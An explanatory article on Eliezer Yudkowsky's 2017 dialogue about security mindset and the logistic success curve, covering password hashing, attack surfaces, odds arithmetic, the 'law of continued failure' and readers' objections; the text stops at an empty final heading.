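# Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve: Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue

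## The dialogue and the kind of thinking it calls for

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence. It appeared on 26 November 2017 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. One speaker, Coral, is a computer security professional. The other, Amber, has invested in a company that builds drones, and she wants the drones to be secure. Coral thinks the company's leader will almost certainly not produce secure drones, and that a little expert advice will not change this. Yudkowsky's underlying concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thinks its builders face the same kind of difficulty.

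Yudkowsky had published a first part, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the day before. In it, the same two characters discuss why secure software is so hard to write. Most of the ideas Coral applies to the drone company come from that conversation, and a reader who skips it is likely to find Coral merely rude.

### Amber's request

Two days after their first talk, Amber asks Coral a seemingly general question about how much security mindset matters when someone builds a whole new kind of system. Security mindset is, roughly, the habit of asking how a system could fail. Coral first asks how new the system is. Someone building a simple device for the Internet can look up the usual defences and rely on software that professionals have already checked. Someone building a truly novel system has nothing to look up, and Coral warns that a good programmer's normal wariness will not be enough.

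Amber has a particular project in mind, a company that has raised a hundred million dollars to build "merchant drones". The drones would fly around countries with poor market infrastructure, buying and selling goods and using machine learning to decide what prices to pay. The people at the company plan to start thinking about security and the law once they have a prototype and a small pilot market. Amber says that nobody will know how customers use the drones before then, so any plan would be guesswork. Coral is appalled. She thinks the company is about security and regulatory compliance (and marketing, like every company), and that it is a severe error to think it is about drone hardware or machine learning.

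Mr. Topaz, who runs the project, appears only through Amber's account of him. She once suggested to him that somebody might fool the drones into handing out money, and he answered that of course the company would not program them to give money to just anyone. Amber asks Coral to pass him a few tips for when the time comes. Coral answers that there is nothing she can do for Amber, but later concedes, "I can't succeed, but I could try," when Amber pleads with her to go to Topaz and just try.

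Amber then tells Coral that she must not be harsh or open with strange edge cases, and that she should begin with the easy measures, because Topaz is afraid that a competitor will reach the market first. Coral puts the odds against success at a million to one. She also sees little hope in Amber's other ideas, such as a special adviser on robustness or a better-funded rival company. Amber is not discouraged and offers to arrange a meeting. Coral agrees, remarking in the last line that she has never tried anything "quite this doomed before". The dialogue ends before the meeting with Topaz takes place.

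### Two halves of a mindset

Coral admits that Amber may be misrepresenting Topaz. But if the account is fair, the remark about the money is enough for her to conclude that Topaz was picturing drones that did what he meant them to do. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, had described the opposite habit in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), a *Wired* column that he later posted on his blog as *The Security Mindset*.

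Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card to mail to the manufacturer, which would then send the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. When he learned of SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. He wondered how much of this way of thinking is innate, but he also praised a University of Washington course that tried to teach it. One student there noticed that she had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name.

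Within a week, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a point in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* that matters more to Yudkowsky's argument than the ant example does. Companies that did not want replies to their emails often used a made-up sender's address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Then somebody registered the domain and received everything that people and mail servers sent back, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by predicting what mail might go to that address and which kinds were dangerous. It could also have stopped using the address simply because sending mail to a stranger's domain is a bad idea, without predicting anything. Felten preferred the second course because it does not depend on anyone being clever.

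Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into an easier half and a harder half. Coral calls the easier half "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining particular attacks, including weird ones, and blocking each. Amber suggests calling the harder half "deep security", and Coral accepts the name without enthusiasm. It means guarding against errors in one's own assumptions by redesigning a system so that its safety depends on fewer, more reliable ones. Coral grants that the division is unconventional, though she thinks working security professionals have both halves in mind when they use Schneier's term.

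In the email case, an ordinary paranoid hears about donotreply.com, judges that an attacker is unlikely to register it, and turns to more urgent matters. Someone with deep security notices that a belief about the system, "this mail goes nowhere", was false, and looks for a way to avoid relying on it, perhaps by leaving the original text out of bounced messages. Coral gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. Even if no data is stolen, the crash proves that some code does not behave as its programmers believed, and nobody can say what else that code might do.

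Coral places the "happy innocents" below both levels. They do not ask how their system might fail and cannot answer usefully when someone else asks. Her example is an amateur who invents a cipher that combines the data, bit by bit, with a repeated password, so that wherever the data are all zeros, the output is the password. If asked for a weakness, he may say that the cipher is so strong that a user who forgets the password will lose the data forever. By Amber's account, Topaz is also a happy innocent.

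### Hiding passwords and not storing them

Coral's main example is a password file. A computer has to check whether a user has typed the right password, and the simplest way is to compare it with a stored list. An attacker will want to read the list, so someone with ordinary paranoia puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. This works only if nobody can read the file, and Coral dislikes having to assume that. The protective code runs less often than other code, so it is more likely to contain bugs, and there may be a way to reach the disk that bypasses it.

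Passwords can leak by a route that involves no attacker for an ordinary paranoid to imagine. *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson's 1979 history of the Unix password scheme, describes an accident at MIT in the early 1960s. One administrator was editing the guarded password file while another was editing the message of the day. A design error swapped their temporary files, and the computer printed the passwords on the terminal of everyone who logged in.

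Amber proposes encrypting the password file. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a login, so the key has to be somewhere on the machine, where an attacker can look for it. Amber still thinks it is better if the attacker has to steal two things instead of one. Coral asks why, in that case, she wouldn't use seven keys in seven hiding places.

Using seven keys may add little protection, because an attacker who has read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the same method will yield the other keys. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding any given key. If the discoveries were independent, the chance of finding all seven would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Because they are not independent, the chance of losing all seven is close to the chance that a way to read the disk exists and that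 someone finds it, which could still be one in ten. Adding keys could even raise that chance, since each hiding place needs extra code, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

Yudkowsky's earlier page on the same theme, *AI safety mindset*, gives a historical example of an added component making a system less secure. The designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a "reflector" that sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, and that regularity greatly helped the codebreakers.

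Coral's solution is to store no passwords. When a user chooses a password, the computer puts it through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. It stores the result and discards the password. At the next login, it hashes whatever the user types and compares the two results. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing one in doesn't work because the computer hashes it again and gets a different result.

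Storing only hashes removes the need to assume that nobody can read the file. When the machine could decrypt the passwords, whether with one key or seven, an attacker might trick it into doing so, because decrypting them was part of its normal work. A machine that keeps only hashes can't decrypt them. The new design still assumes that the function is hard to reverse and the passwords are hard to guess. But specialists can study a hash function for years before anyone relies on it, and nobody can do that for every piece of code that might one day access the disk.

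Coral still worries that an intruder might read a password from the computer's memory while the user is typing it. She would also keep the password file unreadable, in case the hash has a secret weakness, and would "salt" the hashes. Morris and Thompson explained that a system salts a password by adding a random number to it before hashing, so that an attacker cannot test one guess against the whole file at once. With their 12-bit numbers, testing a guess against a large collection of passwords took up to 4,096 times the work.

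Current official guidance in the United States ranks the two defenses in the same order. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) for NIST, the national standards agency, requires passwords to be salted and hashed. It recommends a separately stored secret key, which was Amber's idea, as an extra layer on top of the hash.

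### Optimization pressure

Programmers already have to stop their programs from crashing, which is also unexpected behaviour, so Amber reasonably asks why keeping out intruders should be a different kind of problem. Coral answers with a hypothetical program that takes in one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, per session. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰, and she supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer did not intend.

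That is a huge number of bad inputs, but only one in 10²³⁰⁰ of the total. A computer that had tried a billion random inputs every second since the beginning of the universe would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶. Its chance of having hit a bad one would have more than two thousand zeros after the decimal point. Random testing will therefore, in practice, never reveal the fault. But an attacker who understands the program can work out what a bad input would have to look like and construct one.

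Amber takes this to mean that the trouble lies in having an intelligent enemy. Coral calls that almost right, but attributes the trouble to optimization, meaning any non-random search, by an attacker or inside the system, that makes rare states likely. Even the cleverest enemy can't exploit a program that has no bad inputs. But if a program has some, a designer who has considered only the likely ones leaves it vulnerable to any such search.

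Anderson and Needham drew a similar contrast much earlier, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, between a computer that goes wrong by accident and one that an opponent controls, which goes wrong at the worst possible moment. In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy at night, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with a stranger's, then withdrew the stranger's money using his own PIN. Honest customers would never have produced such a card, however long the machines ran. Merchant drones would be exposed in much the same way, since anyone who found a pattern of offers that confused the pricing software could profit by repeating it.

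### The safety story

If testing cannot find the dangerous states, confidence in a system has to come from reasoning about it. Coral uses the term "safety story" for the chain of arguments and factual assumptions that supports the belief that a system is safe. According to LessWrong's reference page *Security Mindset*, a good safety story makes few assumptions, each of them very certain, and ends in a meaningful guarantee. Coral adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one. Extra defences are welcome too, provided that one of them is meant to hold by itself. For example, the National Security Agency could easily break a message that an amateur had encrypted with twenty home-made codes in a row, hoping that at least one was good.

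As practice, Coral suggests writing the story down and checking whether one believes it, though she warns that this advice will probably not work. Amber begins with "the login system works to keep out attackers". Coral rejects this because it only asserts that the system succeeds. "Nobody can guess the password" has the same defect, since it gives no reason why the attacker fails. Amber tries "too hard to guess", and then "high-enough entropy", but Coral objects to "too" and "enough" because both words describe the password relative to what Amber wants. Coral wants neutral facts, and eventually supplies two. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning that it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities. The second is that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.

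Statements like these let readers calculate the risk. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, a trillion guesses have roughly one chance in 1,100 of hitting a password. Whether that is low enough depends on what the password protects.

The trillion needs support as well, and Coral breaks it down into three assumptions: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Over thirty days that allows some 780 billion guesses, just under the limit. The story also depends on the attacker guessing through the login screen, which Coral does not mention. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computer with no delay between them. At a billion a second, he would make a trillion guesses in about seventeen minutes and try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in thirteen days. NIST treats the two situations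 separately, requiring systems to limit failed logins and also to use hash functions that make each guess require a lot of computation.

The claim about entropy can also fail without anyone noticing. Morris and Thompson described a computer centre that stopped letting users choose their own passwords and issued random ones instead, each with eight characters drawn from 36 letters and digits. Trying every such combination on a computer of the time would have taken 112 years. But the program that generated the passwords had only 2¹⁵ (32,768) possible starting values, and so could produce only that many passwords. This gave them 15 bits of entropy instead of the 41 they appeared to have. A friendly user tried them all in about a minute of machine time and recovered every password that the system had issued.

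## Why security cannot be added late or by an adviser

In the MIRI dialogue, Amber keeps asking, in different ways, why Topaz can't build the drones first and make them secure afterwards, with help. Coral's answers concern engineering, time and people. Her claims about people are the boldest, and she has the least evidence for them.

### What an attacker can reach

Amber imagines an operating system that lets anyone in. She says its makers could surely spend a couple of days rewriting every service exposed to the Internet to ask for a password. Coral replies that they must robustly build everything exposed to an attacker, everything those parts interact with, and everything that *those* parts interact with.

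The password prompt itself can be a vulnerability, because it reads whatever a stranger types before verifying who they are. If it passes an overlong name to an older routine that does not check lengths, an attacker may get in without a password.

The requirement also spreads quickly to other components. Suppose ten exposed services each rely on five other components, and each of those on five more. The attack surface, meaning all the parts an attacker can reach or influence, could include 310 components. Coral concludes that a team wanting security has to build less. OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular general-purpose version of Linux, can do, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code or keep that many assumptions in mind.

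John Maxwell, a self-described non-expert who had recently taken a computer security class, disputed this in the comments on the dialogue at the forum LessWrong. His counterexample was Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines, so that an attacker who takes over one machine cannot simply read the others. A comparatively small layer of software, the hypervisor, keeps the machines apart. This makes the "trusted computing base", security engineers' term for the parts on which everything else depends, much smaller. Maxwell wrote that, to a first approximation, only the hypervisor has to be perfect.

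One commenter answered that a secure hypervisor does not make a secure system. Another commenter in the same MIRI thread, who thought Qubes brilliant, explained that isolating an application does not help if the flaw is in the application that handles the valuable data. Attackers have also sometimes broken out through the hypervisor or inferred secrets from how long operations take. This commenter added that Qubes also fits Coral's account because its designers accepted limits on graphics, speed and ease of use before they wrote any code, and its leaders were security experts with "infinite internal political capital".

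Maxwell is right about the rule as Coral words it, since good isolation breaks the chain of parts that touch other parts. But somebody has to decide which parts to isolate, and this is awkward with merchant drones because the pricing software both deals with strangers and spends the money. Topaz could still separate that software from the cash. He could do this quite late, perhaps by adding a small separate program that limits daily payments to a fixed sum, whatever price the pricing software proposed.

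The commenter who defended Coral on Qubes also offered a counterexample, Apple's iOS. He had not expected it to become so secure, because he thought Apple was weak on security and tended to put interface design ahead of it. The first iPhone, in 2007, ran its applications with full administrative rights. Apple began confining outside developers' applications in 2008, and in 2011 it began randomizing where programs sit in memory, which makes many attacks harder. So a company can add a great deal of security late. However, Apple controlled the hardware, the operating system and the app store, so it could impose changes that an outside adviser could only suggest.

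### The price in time

Amber asks whether the extra work could take just a couple more weeks. Coral tells her to expect at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, compared with a careless project that has the same people and tools. By that rule, a two-year project would take at least three years and a ten-year project at least twelve. Coral calls this a very optimistic lower bound but gives no data for it.

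Coral argues that building software securely cannot take less time than building it carelessly. If somebody finds an unusually fast way to build software carefully, a rival with equal resources can use the same method without the checks and ship sooner.

A careless team that ships early may lose the time it saved when it has to repair what it released. Google has measured some of this. *Rust in Android* (November 2025), by Google's Jeff Vander Stoep, compares changes to Android written in C++ with changes written in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. One example of such misuse is the buffer overflow that Amber begs Coral not to mention to Topaz. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of around 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. Engineers had to withdraw Rust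 changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent 25% less time in code review.

This is close to what Amber hoped for when she suggested that good security practice might make a project cleaner and therefore faster. Coral said she had trouble seeing why anyone would even consider that. She also said there would never be a language in which it is "the least bit difficult to write bad programs", but Rust makes one important family of them difficult to write.

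Her argument about rivals still holds, because it assumes that both teams have the same tools. A competitor can use Rust too, and skip the review. But a real team doesn't necessarily have to give up speed to become more secure, since many real teams are not using the best tools available.

Google wrote new Android code in Rust and left much of the old code alone, avoiding the complete restart that Amber fears Coral will demand of Topaz. Memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025.

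Programmers have understood memory errors for decades, though, and no compiler can detect that a customer has talked a drone into overpaying for a goat. Switching to a language like Rust would therefore not secure the new part of Topaz's system. Google's figures don't test Coral's 50% for projects of that kind.

### The adviser and the cofounder

Amber next suggests that the investors press Topaz to appoint a Special Advisor on Robustness. Coral compares this to building a house while touching the bricks only with tweezers. She says a secure operating system needs three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. She guesses that the drone company also needs a cofounder with the security mindset, whom the other founders personally trust. An outsider would have to win an argument every time she wanted some convenient service switched off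 by default, and she would use up the others' goodwill long before she had dealt with every service. Coral admits that corporate politics is slightly outside her expertise.

She also doubts that Topaz or his investors could find the right person. Her argument draws on an idea from Paul Graham, an essayist and startup investor, that she calls the Design Paradox. People with good taste in design can recognize it in others, but most chief executives lack it, so they can't tell which designer to hire. On this view, Samsung could not simply have hired another Steve Jobs, because it would have ended up with someone good at impersonating him in front of executives. Similarly, an investor without the security mindset will probably choose someone who looks sober and talks a lot about risk.

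The paradox makes hiring seriously difficult but not impossible, and Coral suggests a way round it, perhaps without noticing. Amber could back a project led by someone Bruce Schneier vouches for. An investor who cannot judge security may still be able to find out whom security professionals respect.

A commenter on the dialogue described another way around this problem. A large medical-equipment company decided that security mattered and put one of its own managers, a former developer, in charge of it. He hired consultants, took training courses and went to hacker conferences such as DEF CON. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and hire good people. A second large company tried the same approach, but its security staff grew tired of having no political capital and left. These are one person's anecdotes, but they suggest that an organization can learn to recognize security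 skill, and that its security staff still need authority once it has.

Maxwell's best historical case is PayPal, which succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, although its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem. This counts against Coral's view that security has to come first, but less against her view of who must be in charge, because Max Levchin, who led the technical work against fraud, was a cofounder with a background in cryptography. PayPal also had a leader who took the losses seriously once they appeared, and Topaz may not have one.

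Several readers asked why Coral doesn't propose a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who finds a security hole. One suggested letting people attack a sandboxed version of the drones, and another suggested paying $10 million per hole. A bounty is a good idea because it gets people to try hard to break the system before criminals do. But a third reader pointed out that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that the person in charge considers unimportant. Topaz thinks buffer overflows are silly, so he would be a poor judge of claims.

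Even a bounty offered in good faith only pays for reports of holes, and somebody at the company would still have to redesign the drones. According to LessWrong's reference page on the security mindset, finding holes takes a different mindset from building a tight argument that a system is secure.

### Evidence from a password form

Amber doubts that so many successful people could lack a skill they need. Coral responds by pointing to websites that require passwords to mix capitals, small letters and numbers. Such a site accepts "Password1!" and rejects "correct horse battery staple", a long phrase from an *XKCD* comic. Coral takes the rule as proof that nobody at the company had both the knowledge to see the mistake and the status to tell the chief executive.

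Coral is right about the rule that passwords must mix character types. The current NIST guideline by Temoshok and colleagues forbids services that follow it from imposing this rule, while the 2017 edition only advised against it. NIST gives the same example as Coral, that someone who wanted "password" is likely to pick "Password1!" when required to add a capital, a number and a symbol. The guideline instead requires at least 15 characters when the password is the only safeguard. It also requires a check against a list of common and stolen passwords, although Coral makes fun of an executive who boasts of having such a list.

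It is less clear whether a website with this rule lacked a security expert. NIST had encouraged such rules in the early 2000s, and Bill Burr, who wrote that advice, said publicly in August 2017 that he regretted much of it. A website with the rule three months later might have had an expert who was following out-of-date official guidance.

Another innocent explanation, Maxwell said, is that a program can easily check for a punctuation mark but can't easily measure how hard a password is to guess, because that depends on how the user chose it. A server that receives "aaaaaaaaaa" has no way to determine whether it came from a lazy person or, improbably, from a random generator.

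Maxwell's strongest objection concerns incentives. Many companies lose little when a customer's password is weak, so they spend little on preventing it. A drone company has much more reason to care if strangers can trick it out of its cash. Coral treats carelessness when little is at stake as evidence of incompetence when the stakes are high. Maxwell had seen the effect of weak incentives at one of his employers, which paid expensive consultants to examine its code after a serious data breach, but hired no security team and never took a basic step that would have stopped the same flaw from recurring. Engineers there had little to gain by preventing an attack that might never come.

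### Whether anyone can learn it

Coral says the security mindset seems to be a talent separate from general intelligence and programming ability. Maxwell took her to mean that people are either born with it or never have it. He thought there was little evidence for this, and guessed that ordinary paranoia and its deeper form lie on a continuum. Exam scores in his security class formed a single hump, with no separate cluster of gifted students. This is weak evidence for a continuum, because an exam may test knowledge more than habits of thought.

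Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the mindset is often untrainable. He thought Yudkowsky had wanted to bring the hypothesis to readers' attention, not to defend it in detail.

Yudkowsky relies on Schneier, who is ambivalent about how hard the security mindset is to acquire. Schneier wrote that it is "far easier" to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than the security mindset. Yet he ends the same column, as posted on Schneier on Security, by saying that anyone can exercise the mindset by looking at the world from an attacker's point of view.

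*The Security Mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the term. It divides the mindset into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating whether the resulting flaws matter. These aspects develop in different ways, which fits poorly with the idea that the mindset is a single gift people either have or lack. The participants also reported tensions at work and strain on their mental health and relationships, so a company may struggle to keep such people even when it can recognize them. But everyone interviewed already claimed the mindset, so the study cannot show how rare the mindset is or whether others could acquire it.

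Coral's claim that the skill is separate from technical ability has some support. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people using AI agents under attack, found that those who noticed the attacks differed from the rest in habitual scepticism, not technical knowledge. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, on choosing military cyber staff, describes an earlier study of 139 people in cybersecurity jobs. Their superiors' ratings of them had no significant relationship with technical knowledge but did correlate with problem-solving ability, at 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. These ratings may be unreliable, however, if Coral is right about the Design Paradox.

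The same paper cites a finding that military cybersecurity staff are more suspicious than other personnel, and that suspicion is higher among those with more years in the role. Perhaps people become more suspicious by doing the work, or perhaps trusting people leave. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* found developers questioning assumptions and thinking like adversaries on two popular question-and-answer sites, which bears on how rare the security mindset is. But people who choose to discuss phishing online are not a random sample of programmers.

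Like playing the violin, the security mindset can therefore be separate from intelligence and still be learnable. Coral's verdict on Topaz does not depend on the mindset being innate, because learning it takes years, as it did for the manager at the medical-equipment company, and Topaz sees no reason to start.

### When insecurity is acceptable

Coral does not think every programmer should work like the developers of OpenBSD. If a product is not connected to the Internet, has too few users for one to turn hostile, handles no money or valuable data, and cannot injure anyone, she would fix bugs as they appear. But it takes some security mindset to know which products meet these conditions.

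She then asks whether Topaz's drones might come close. Do they carry only a small part of the company's cash on any day? Could the company repay every customer if it lost everything in transit? Do customers get paper receipts, which somebody checks by hand each evening? Amber cheerfully answers no. These are the most practical suggestions in the dialogue, because they would limit the damage even if the pricing software remained insecure, and Topaz could adopt them without Bruce Schneier's expertise in security.

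A commenter who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy wanted to extend the exception much further. Fraud accounts for a small share of big companies' yearly costs. They would fail if the losses were a hundred times larger, but they think that unlikely, so they take some precautions and decline the elaborate ones that security experts want. He saw no strategic mistake in this. Another reader replied that someone who sees many small holes should be unsure whether one of them will suddenly grow.

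The consultant has the better case on card fraud. Companies have years of loss figures, each theft is usually small, and banks can often reimburse the victim. A new drone network has no such record, and all its drones would presumably run the same software. A thief who learned to cheat one drone could cheat the whole fleet the same day, and the company might not notice until it checked its accounts.

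## The logistic success curve and what it says about effort

Amber also argues in the MIRI dialogue that helping Topaz is worthwhile even if his prospects are as bad as Coral believes. Raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10%, she says, would be worth a great deal to the countries that need them. Coral doesn't deny that ten percentage points would be valuable, but she objects that hard work on a project like this doesn't add percentage points to the chance of success: "The distances are measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points."

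### Odds and percentage points

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, or p/(1 − p). A project with a 15% chance of success has odds of 15/85, about 0.18. Coral quotes the odds against success, so her 1,000,000:1 means a million chances of failing for each chance of succeeding.

The curve comes from taking logarithms. If x is the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the log odds), then

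p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Multiplying the odds by five adds about 1.6 to x, wherever the project starts. The resulting gain in probability depends on the slope of the curve, which is p(1 − p). The slope is greatest at even odds, where it is 0.25. It is still about 0.13 at a 15% chance, but only about a millionth at one chance in a million.

Coral imagines that she and Amber are very polite to Topaz, get a few tips across, and quintuple his chances. The odds against him fall from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, which adds about four chances in a million. In percentage points, Coral says, he has gone from 0.0% to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would lift a project with a 15% chance of success to about 47%, an increase some 80,000 times as large. A 15% chance corresponds to odds of about 0.176, which become 0.88 when multiplied by five, and 0.88/1.88 is about 0.47.

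Topaz would need almost nine fivefold gains in a row to reach even odds:

| Fivefold gains | Failure : success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 : 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 200,000 : 1 | 0.0005% |
| 4 | 1,600 : 1 | 0.06% |
| 6 | 64 : 1 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 12.8 : 1 | 7% |
| 8 | 2.56 : 1 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.51 : 1 | 66% |

Amber's ten percentage points would take more than seven of them, or odds about 111,000 times better than Topaz has now.

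The same arithmetic applies to setbacks. Coral remarks that if Topaz hears a competitor behind him and rushes, his chance of success could drop tenfold, again from 0.0% to 0.0%. If a project with a 15% chance saw its odds fall tenfold, its chance would drop to less than 2%. A race could therefore ruin a competent rival's chances while barely changing Topaz's.

An extra four chances in a million can still be valuable. Suppose secure drones would be worth $10 billion to the countries Amber wants to help. Then multiplying her odds by five is worth $40,000, probably more than Coral charges for an afternoon. But the same fivefold gain in odds would be worth about $3.2 billion at a project with equal stakes and a 15% chance of success. Coral's advice to "triage our efforts" is a comparison of this kind, and it applies only if there is another project to help. Coral does agree to see Topaz, noting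 that she has low opportunity costs because she is a character in a dialogue.

### The law of continued failure

Coral calls the move from 0.0% to 0.0% one way to look at the "law of continued failure". Yudkowsky had stated this law about six weeks earlier in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced on 16 October. His example is a country that uses nine-digit numbers, evidently American Social Security numbers, as passwords for everyone's bank accounts and credit applications. He wrote that a country incompetent enough to do this will not correct course after a disaster exposes a hundred million of the numbers, because a country competent enough to react well would not have made the mistake.

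Yudkowsky meant the law to counter the common hope that an organization performing badly now will start acting sensibly after the next shock. He allowed that this hope can be justified when a system already does most of the important things right and fails at only one or two steps. But people who are making many mistakes at once don't recognize them as mistakes, so they can't simply stop making them when the stakes rise.

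His evidence is modest. He mentioned experiments in which payment reduced overconfidence and political bias without eliminating them. He also recalled that in MIRI's early days, people who had planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. Both suggest that bad habits persist, but neither concerns an organization that has just suffered a disaster. Apple and PayPal improved greatly after weak starts in security. A defender of the law can answer that they must have been nearly competent already, but one could say that about any organization that has recovered. The law is useful for forecasting only if someone counts an organization's failings beforehand.

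Coral can at least do that with Topaz. Any one of the failings Amber has described could ruin the project, so fixing one still leaves him with very poor odds.

### When effort multiplies the odds

Any probability can be converted into log odds and placed on the S-shaped curve, so the curve alone implies nothing about drones. Coral's substantive claim is that help tends to multiply a project's odds, and that a given kind of help does not add more percentage points just because the project needs them. The claim that success follows a logistic curve *in effort*, measured in hours or dollars, is stronger because it requires each unit of effort to multiply the odds by the same factor.

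Equal amounts of work often won't improve the odds of success by the same factor. The first day of work might set a firm limit on what each drone can spend, while the hundredth might find one more minor bug. Replacing the person in charge might improve the odds a thousandfold in a single step.

A short model that does produce the curve came out of a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, in a thread begun by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). Suppose that solving alignment requires research whose quality exceeds some threshold T. Nobody knows how good the research will turn out to be, but its quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, with mean m and scale s. The chance that quality exceeds T is then

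p = 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

This is the earlier formula with x equal to (m − T)/s. Raising the expected quality m by one unit therefore adds 1/s to the log odds, whatever the threshold T is. An optimist who thinks T is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high will agree about how much a piece of research has helped, even though they disagree about p.

The result depends on the shape of the tails. If quality followed a normal distribution, an improvement of one standard deviation would take a 15% project to about 49%, much as before, but it would raise a one-in-a-million chance almost ninetyfold, to roughly one in 11,500. With much fatter tails, the same improvement would hardly change the one-in-a-million chance. The model also doesn't specify how much work it takes to raise m. If each improvement takes more work than the last, the chance of success is no longer a logistic function of effort.

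However, Coral's advice about Topaz depends only on the bottom of the curve. If a drone system has twenty independent parts that must all be secure, and each has a 50% chance of being secure, the whole system has about one chance in a million. Making one part certain to be secure doubles that chance, as does each later repair, until the twentieth raises it from 50% to 100%. This curve isn't logistic, because it never flattens at the top, but the first few repairs are as disappointing as Coral says.

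### Doubting the million

John Maxwell, the commenter who cited Qubes against Coral, also objected to her number. He asked whether she thought she could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once, and how long she had spent looking for stories that did not fit her theory, like Max Levchin's at PayPal. He said the people he would trust to write secure software would be more sceptical of themselves and allow that their model might be wrong.

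This objection is serious because Coral concedes that Amber may have misrepresented Topaz, and the chance of that is surely far greater than one in a million. Strictly, 1,000,000:1 can only be her estimate assuming Amber's account is right, and an overall estimate has to include the case where it is wrong.

The difference this makes is very large. Take some invented figures, and say that Amber is 90% confident in Coral's odds but gives a 10% chance to a kinder view, on which Topaz starts at 15%. Good advice would improve his odds fivefold either way. His overall chance before the advice is almost exactly 1.5%, nearly all of it from the kinder view. Afterwards it is about 4.7%:

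0.9 × 0.000005 + 0.1 × 0.469 ≈ 0.047

The advice therefore adds about 3.2 percentage points to the chance of success, roughly 8,000 times the gain implied by Coral's odds. If Amber gave the kinder view only one chance in a thousand, the gain would still be about eighty times Coral's figure.

Yudkowsky partly answers this in his later writing. He argues that errors in a plan more often make the work harder than easier. If you are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, for example, your rocket usually explodes sooner than you expected. This gives Amber a reason to put less weight on the kinder view. But bad surprises can hardly lower a one-in-a-million chance of success, so if doubt about the estimate changes it appreciably, the change must be upward.

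The calculation also assumes that advice works equally well in both cases. If Topaz is better than Amber reported, he may already know what Coral would tell him. Still, Maxwell's point undermines the step from "I think this is hopeless" to "effort here is worth nothing". A triage decision should depend on how the 3.2 points compare with what the same effort could achieve elsewhere, and Coral never makes that comparison.

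### Assuming that Coral is wrong

Amber's response to the bad odds sounds similar. She says that perhaps she should "just condition on everything you say being false", since she can only win if Coral is mistaken. Coral asks whether she says this often. Amber says she does whenever victory starts to seem sufficiently unlikely.

In the invented example, Amber would be treating the kinder view as certain. She would think that Topaz had a 15% chance, rising to 47% with advice, when her honest estimates were 1.5% and 4.7%. If advice were free, she would send Coral to see him under either set of estimates. Her choice would change when an action could do harm in the world she actually expects. If she believed the 47%, she might put in more money and tell customers that the drones will probably be safe, whereas at 4.7% she would look for another project and try to limit what a thief could take.

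The error also compounds. Suppose Amber makes several independent assumptions of this kind, each with a one in ten chance of being true. After two, she is planning for a world with a 1% chance of being real. After six, the chance is one in a million, which is no better than Topaz's original prospects. Coral says she could "maybe, maybe" see somebody doing this once in a lifetime, but she says doing it more often is madness.

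### Death with dignity

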